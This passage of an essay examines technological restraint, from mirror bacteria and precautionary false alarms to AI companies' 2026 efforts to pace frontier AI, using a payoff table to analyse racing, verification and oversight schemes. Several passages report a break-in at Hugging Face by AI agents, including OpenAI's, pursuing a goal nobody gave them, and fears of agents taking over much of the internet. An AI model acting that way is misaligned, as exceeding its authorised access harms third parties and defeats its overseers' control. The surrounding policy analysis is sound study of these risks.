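Biologists are now trying to prevent a danger much earlier. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it could feed and spread, nobody could remove it from the environment.

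A group of scientists asked other researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support such work, unless convincing evidence of safety appeared. They thought building one would take at least a decade. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves before giving up that aim. They did not object to individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

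Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. Much of the disagreement since has been about how early to stop the research. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that would make mirror proteins, could help manufacture drugs, but it would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror bacterium.

The conditions for restraining work on mirror bacteria are about as good as they could be, because the danger is some way off, few laboratories have the skills to make them, and nobody is known to be making money from them. But the warning is not binding, and it will take years to find out whether it has worked. Even if it does, we would learn little about how to restrain a technology that is already profitable.

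### How often do alarms turn out to be false?

These cases could mislead readers about how often warnings are right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) has the same problem on a larger scale. Most of its cases, including asbestos, CFCs and leaded petrol, involve warnings that people ignored and that later proved correct. For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable.

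The second volume tried to fill this gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. Their list breaks down as follows:

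| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution created a risk of its own | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

All four false alarms were American. Officials encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 to offset losses from a disease that did much less damage than they expected. They required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in rats, and held back food irradiation long after studies had found irradiated food safe to eat.

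The most harmful false alarm was over swine flu. In early 1976 a soldier died of a new strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the advisory committee barely discussed the idea. Storing the vaccine would have kept the choice open, though others feared that distribution would then take too long.

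Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that they called many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. For example, they treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin in the soil was dangerous. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental regulation, complained in an article carried by Cambridge Network that the "high confidence" test was subjective. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

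Their definition also leaves out a lot of harm. It excludes the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism because no regulator acted on it, even though the claim led many British parents to leave their children unprotected against measles.

The study also doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautions, or about 5 per cent, are mistaken, because its cases came mostly from a few books and articles attacking regulation and are not a fair sample. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as either "real" or "false alarm", one in eight was a false alarm. If a quarter of the unclear cases also turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 12. A better study would trace what happened to every serious warning from a particular year, such as 1980. The present evidence does show that many supposed examples of overreaction were not overreactions.

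### Would someone have built it anyway?

A deeper objection is that restraint only postpones what is bound to happen. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. One of Sandberg's examples is Charles Babbage, who imagined a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers built most of his machine in 1991.

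The example supports the conjecture but also shows that the conjecture implies little about timing. The machine arrived more than 160 years late, although Sandberg notes that Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts. Someone can believe that every technology eventually arrives and still try to delay a dangerous one until people have a defence against it.

Some writers claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, a view that Cosmos Institute quotes and disputes. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, argues that early accidents have lasting effects because of lock-in. He thinks policy can probably have a big influence on the timing, order and details of technologies, but suspects that the major ones will eventually appear in some form. His view fits the historical cases fairly well. For example, people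 kept using refrigerators after the Montreal Protocol changed which chemicals went into them.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, has challenged the idea that people cannot slow a technology down. As Matuschak, in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, summarises her argument, people who work on AI have come to treat slowing it as impossible without thinking hard about it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated:

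| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives |

These figures are rough, but they suggest that restraint can last even when society loses a great deal from it. They also show that successful restraint can be a mistake: if the estimates for vaccine trials are right, caution led to at least 100,000 deaths.

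Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, raises the main doubt about these examples: it isn't clear who could have collected the money. A drug company would not have earned most of the value of ending a pandemic a month early, and people find it much easier to resist a temptation when the benefits would go to others.

Korzekwa also describes how restraint can reinforce itself and become entrenched. Nuclear power stations at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. When public opposition and regulation slowed construction from about 1970, the industry had fewer chances to learn, and high costs then discouraged further building. But a norm of restraint can also collapse quickly. Climate scientists mostly avoided publishing on geoengineering until the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen did so in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers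 on the subject had grown more than 20-fold.

Maas counts about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology, and says that many need further analysis. The cases include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Some probably aren't examples of restraint. Maas partly attributes the decline of early electric cars, for example, to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further without stopping.

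Estimates of how often restraint succeeds are biased in both directions. People probably underestimate it, because the atomic bomb is famous while a weapon that a committee quietly rejected may be recorded only in an archive. But researchers who search for restraint will also find projects that failed because they were too expensive or didn't work, and may mistake these for restraint.

A list of successes cannot show how often restraint succeeds without a matching list of failures. Suppose a tenth of Maas's candidates, or 16, proved to be genuine restraint. Restraint would have succeeded 80 per cent of the time if only 4 comparable technologies had gone ahead, but about 3 per cent of the time if 500 had. Nobody has compiled the list of failures, so the collections show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely in any particular case.

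### What the successes have in common

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, few people want it, and one authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, the incentives are strong, and many parties are involved. None of the bans he reviews was watertight.

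Low demand explains several apparent successes of restraint. Most countries banned human cloning, but hardly anyone wanted to clone a person. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them in battle. This shows that countries can give up a weapon in advance, but armies had many other ways to disable an enemy. Some armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people.

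The Montreal Protocol is more encouraging because its negotiators faced a large and profitable industry. They changed the incentives by restricting trade with countries that stayed out and by creating a market for substitutes. Substitutes can make up for a lack of other favourable conditions, but only if they do the same job. A country that wants a nuclear deterrent won't accept a substitute that doesn't deter attack.

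Speed, profit and military value each make restraint harder:

| | Speed of change | Profit | Military value | Result of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Fast | Low in 1974, high soon afterwards | High, but not discussed at Asilomar | A short pause and safer laboratories |
| Nuclear weapons | Fast until the 1950s | Low | Very high | Early attempts failed; later ones slowed the spread |
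| Leaded petrol | Fast at first | High | Some, in aircraft fuel | Decades of failure |
| CFCs | Slow by 1974 | High, but substitutes were profitable too | Low | Almost complete phase-out |
| Encryption software | Fast | High | High | Failure |

None of the successes combined all three. Encryption came closest. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption because it feared criminals and hostile countries would use it. Sandberg explains that the export controls largely failed because the software was easy to copy and online commerce was growing. Strong encryption now protects ordinary online shopping.

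Encryption was especially hard to control because it needed no special factory or rare material, so that one failure doesn't prove that such a technology is impossible to restrain. Korzekwa expects the history of nuclear technology to be more relevant to AI if powerful systems require large facilities and equipment that inspectors can easily track. But a data centre training a new AI model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas inspectors could recognise a nuclear power station long before anyone switched it on.

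## Will competitors hold back? The attempt to slow AI in 2026

Inspection matters in a race because a developer may be willing to slow down only if it can see that its rivals are slowing down too. In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said they wanted to slow down, but each had to decide how much to do without knowing what the others would do. They called their aim "pacing", meaning deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves so that safeguards can keep up.

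### Why companies that want to slow down may still race

Suppose two AI companies each choose between slowing down and racing. The numbers show how good each outcome would be for one company, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 8 | 0 |
| The company races | 10 | 3 |

Both companies would rather slow down together, which is worth 8 to each, than race together, which is worth 3. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing is worth 10 rather than 8 if the other slows down, and 3 rather than 0 if the other races. So both race. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

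Enforcement can change which choice is better for a company. If a regulator imposes a fine of more than 3 units on any company that races, racing is worth less than 7 when the rival slows down and less than 0 when the rival races, so slowing down is better in both cases.

Verification can work without a fine if both companies agree to slow down and each will race as soon as it catches the other racing. A company that cheats then gets 10 if nobody notices and 3 if its rival finds out early. If the chance of early detection is *d*, cheating is worth 10 − 7*d* on average, which is less than the 8 from keeping the agreement when *d* is more than 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Inspection can therefore be far from perfect, but it has to be quick, because a company that has built a decisive lead by the time anyone notices keeps the 10.

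Some companies may fear the technology so much that winning alone is worth less to them than slowing down together. If winning alone is worth 6 instead of 10, a company should slow down when it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. Such a company needs only good information to slow down, not the threat of a fine. Having several rivals makes this harder. If there are five rivals and each is 90 per cent likely to slow down, the chance that all of them do is about 59 per cent, just below the 60 per cent threshold.

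OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### From an open letter to the companies' own appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose it if the companies would not agree, but no leading company paused.

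Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for laboratory research, but governments could have used the six months to work out, for example, how to verify a later pause.

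They had not solved that problem by July 2026, when 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, also signed, and commented that pacing would work only if countries did it together and that doing it badly could make things worse.

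In September Amodei went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

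He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, but said that parts of the second would need government support for legal reasons. (Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law.)

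Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, also expressed support but said research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would limit misuse but do little about Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

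The American and Chinese governments, whose cooperation matters most, were both hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. This reading has some basis, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them handle an accident but would not let either see how fast the other was developing AI.

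On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would be relaxed as safety methods improve. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI promised to publish its figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code.

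### What the companies did

OpenAI had begun to slow down before Amodei's essay. In August 2026 it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller ones. In September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*.

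Anthropic acted later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that it had continued to release them in recent months.

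Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model used for this estimate gives a slightly low figure, and expects more from two kinds of waiting period, during which a company is barred from using a new model to develop better ones.

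| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Under way | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model for such research | Promised as an experiment | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| All companies wait 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

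A two-week wait can achieve more than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up. The last two estimates assume that companies keep following the rule, and all of them depend on an uncertain model of how AI speeds up its own development. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland estimates that the longest of these waiting periods would provide less than half a year.

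If the estimate for the pretraining delay is right, Anthropic also gave up very little of its lead. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if slowing down threatened its position. The extra security work may still be valuable.

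Amodei hopes that good practice will spread through a "race to the top", in which recruits and customers reward careful companies and competitors copy them. In the payoff table, such rewards would work like the fine in reverse. A reward of more than 3 units for slowing down would make this the better choice whatever the rival did. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has the most influence of this kind when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even its own standards are woefully inadequate.

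Both companies acted before AI had caused a catastrophe, so they made some use of foresight. But OpenAI slowed down only after its own agents had broken into another company. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, but Amodei's argument for pacing relied partly on the same break-in. The break-in's influence supports the claim that people respond to early warnings, and suggests that forecasts alone had not been enough. It is too early to say whether the response will grow. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

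### Did earlier commitments hold?

AI companies had committed to precautions before 2026. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI promised not to release a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI would also need safeguards during development, even if it never planned to release the model.

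Astra was the first model to test the second promise. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and tightened the controls on the model's development. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had reached that level. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

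OpenAI kept its commitment in one important respect, acting before it was certain and accepting significant costs and delays. But the framework had not prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so the promise about safeguards during development did not cover the agents responsible. Altman has since acknowledged that such frameworks focused on the release of finished models. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expects to substantially improve a model's abilities.

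OpenAI also judges its own compliance. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards for a model, and top management, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject the advice. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the payoff table, this means OpenAI promises to slow down only while its rival does.

Anthropic also weakened a safety commitment because of competition. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The third version, published in February 2026, no longer committed it to pausing regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. Nine months later it delayed a training run anyway, going beyond what its policy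 required. But because the delay was voluntary, Anthropic could also choose to speed up again.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

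- They will monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will check it again.
- A committee of the board will receive the results and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called these standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but they have no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common auditor or single testing method.

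In December the administration set deadlines for some of this work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Nobody can yet judge how thorough the audits will be. Trump's AI task force also has 120 days to report, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the task force's charter covers whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches.

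None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so the Accord is not an agreement on pacing. It could still become part of one, because auditors who can check a company's safeguards might also be able to check whether it is keeping to a speed limit. This would reassure competitors only if they learned the result, but under the Accord each auditor reports to the board of the company it has examined.

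### Four proposals and their assumptions about China

People who disagree about pacing often disagree about what China would do and what outsiders could verify.

| Proposal | Assumption about China | What someone would have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic pacing | The United States can slow down and still stay ahead | That American companies follow the rules |
| A US-China agreement | China may negotiate if the United States shows that it is serious | That neither country exceeds the agreed limits |
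| A global ban | China will stop if its leaders believe that superintelligence would kill them too | That nobody anywhere is secretly building it |
| No slowdown | China will continue whatever the United States does | That American products are safe |

Amodei wants Congress to write domestic pacing into law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block training as well as releases, and a waiting period would prevent AI from improving itself without limit. Such a law would serve the same purpose as the fine in the payoff table. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

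American law cannot bind Chinese companies, so this plan gives up part of the American lead. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months in most cases and supports tighter chip controls to protect it. A slowdown of a year or two would erase it unless the controls lengthened it or China slowed down too. Slowing down only in America is therefore easiest to defend if a few months of extra safety work would make a large difference.

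Lifland doubts it would. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes one. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

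This plan assumes only that China might agree. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could probably measure more easily than a model's safety. Inspectors would still have to tell research from ordinary use in the same data centres. The earlier calculation suggests that even imperfect inspection could deter cheating if it were quick enough, but neither government has yet agreed to let the other's inspectors in.

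Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that no country can win the race, because a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including its makers. They want international monitoring of all large collections of advanced chips, where "large" could mean as few as eight of the best chips of 2024, and they support using force against a country that refuses to stop.

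If they are right, the payoff table is wrong, because racing alone brings disaster instead of a payoff of 10. A government that believed this would have no reason to race, and Chinese leaders want to survive as much as American ones do. But a government that thought the chance of disaster was small might still think winning the race was worth cheating for, so the ban would need the strictest verification of the four.

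Opponents of a slowdown expect China to carry on regardless. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of Trump's task force, said slowing down would not stop adversaries from advancing. The chair, Jay Clayton, argued that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Kupor does want the government to verify companies' safety claims itself. Others distrust the companies' motives. Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) reports that in 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. Albergotti thinks the company's fears are sincere.

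In the payoff table, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too, since 3 is better than 0. But the rival's choice may depend on what it expects the first country to do. A Chinese official who hears that the United States will never slow down has the same reason to race, so an American prediction that China will race may help to make itself true. Such predictions can also be wrong, as when the United States raced against a German bomb programme that had been abandoned. Nobody knows whether China would respond to an American pause, because the United States has not offered one.
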